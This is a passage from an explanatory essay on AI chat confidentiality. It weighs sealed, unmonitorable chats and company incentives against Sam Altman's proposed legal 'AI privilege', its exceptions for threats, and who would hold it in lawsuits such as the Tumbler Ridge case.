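Sealing chats may also reduce a company's legal risk, a benefit that has little to do with privacy. Christakis and Swire note that the more carefully a provider monitors its users, the more evidence it creates for anyone who later sues it for ignoring a danger. A provider that can't read chats has no such records. Plaintiffs could still argue that it *should* have known its assistant was unsafe, and the dispute would then be about how the company designed the model and set its classifiers' thresholds. A law could support this focus on design by requiring outside tests of any assistant that its provider can't monitor.

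Companies don't apply one principle to all their products, either. In the same week that Meta announced Incognito Chat, it ended optional end-to-end encryption for private messages on Instagram, saying few people used it. Meta therefore gave up access to some conversations with its chatbot while regaining access to some conversations between people, the reverse of how Snap treats the two.

### A legal privilege for AI conversations

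Sam Altman has proposed protecting chats by law instead. In June 2025, OpenAI was fighting a court order that required it to preserve users' chats in its dispute with *The New York Times*. He wrote on X that talking to an AI should be like talking to a lawyer or a doctor, and suggested something like an "AI privilege". A privilege is a rule that stops courts from forcing people to reveal certain confidential communications, such as what a client tells a lawyer.

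Legal and technical protections guard against different people. A legal privilege could keep a chat out of court even if the police found it on the user's phone, which a sealed server can't protect. But it wouldn't stop OpenAI's contractors from reading the chat, the company from training on it, or a hacker from stealing it. Legislators can also repeal a privilege, and courts in other countries may not recognize it.

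A privilege could still allow review and referral. A client who asks a lawyer for help with a future crime generally can't claim privilege for that conversation, and therapists in many American states must act on some threats. Altman wants exceptions too, and wrote in September 2025 that automated systems would still look for serious misuse and that people might review the most serious cases, such as threats to someone's life. Such a rule would probably protect the woman's message about her pills but not the football fan's request for help in finding his victim.

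The comparison with doctors and lawyers is incomplete because they accept duties in exchange for their clients' confidence. They need a licence, must meet a professional standard and can lose the right to practise. OpenAI would get the confidentiality without the duties unless a law imposed both.

It also matters who could invoke the privilege. Attorney-client privilege belongs to the client, who can waive it. If an AI provider could invoke the privilege for chats, OpenAI might use it to withhold chats from the families suing it over Tumbler Ridge. A law that gave the privilege only to users would avoid this problem when the injured person is the user, who could hand over the chat. The families would still need an exception, because the privilege would belong to the user who killed their children.
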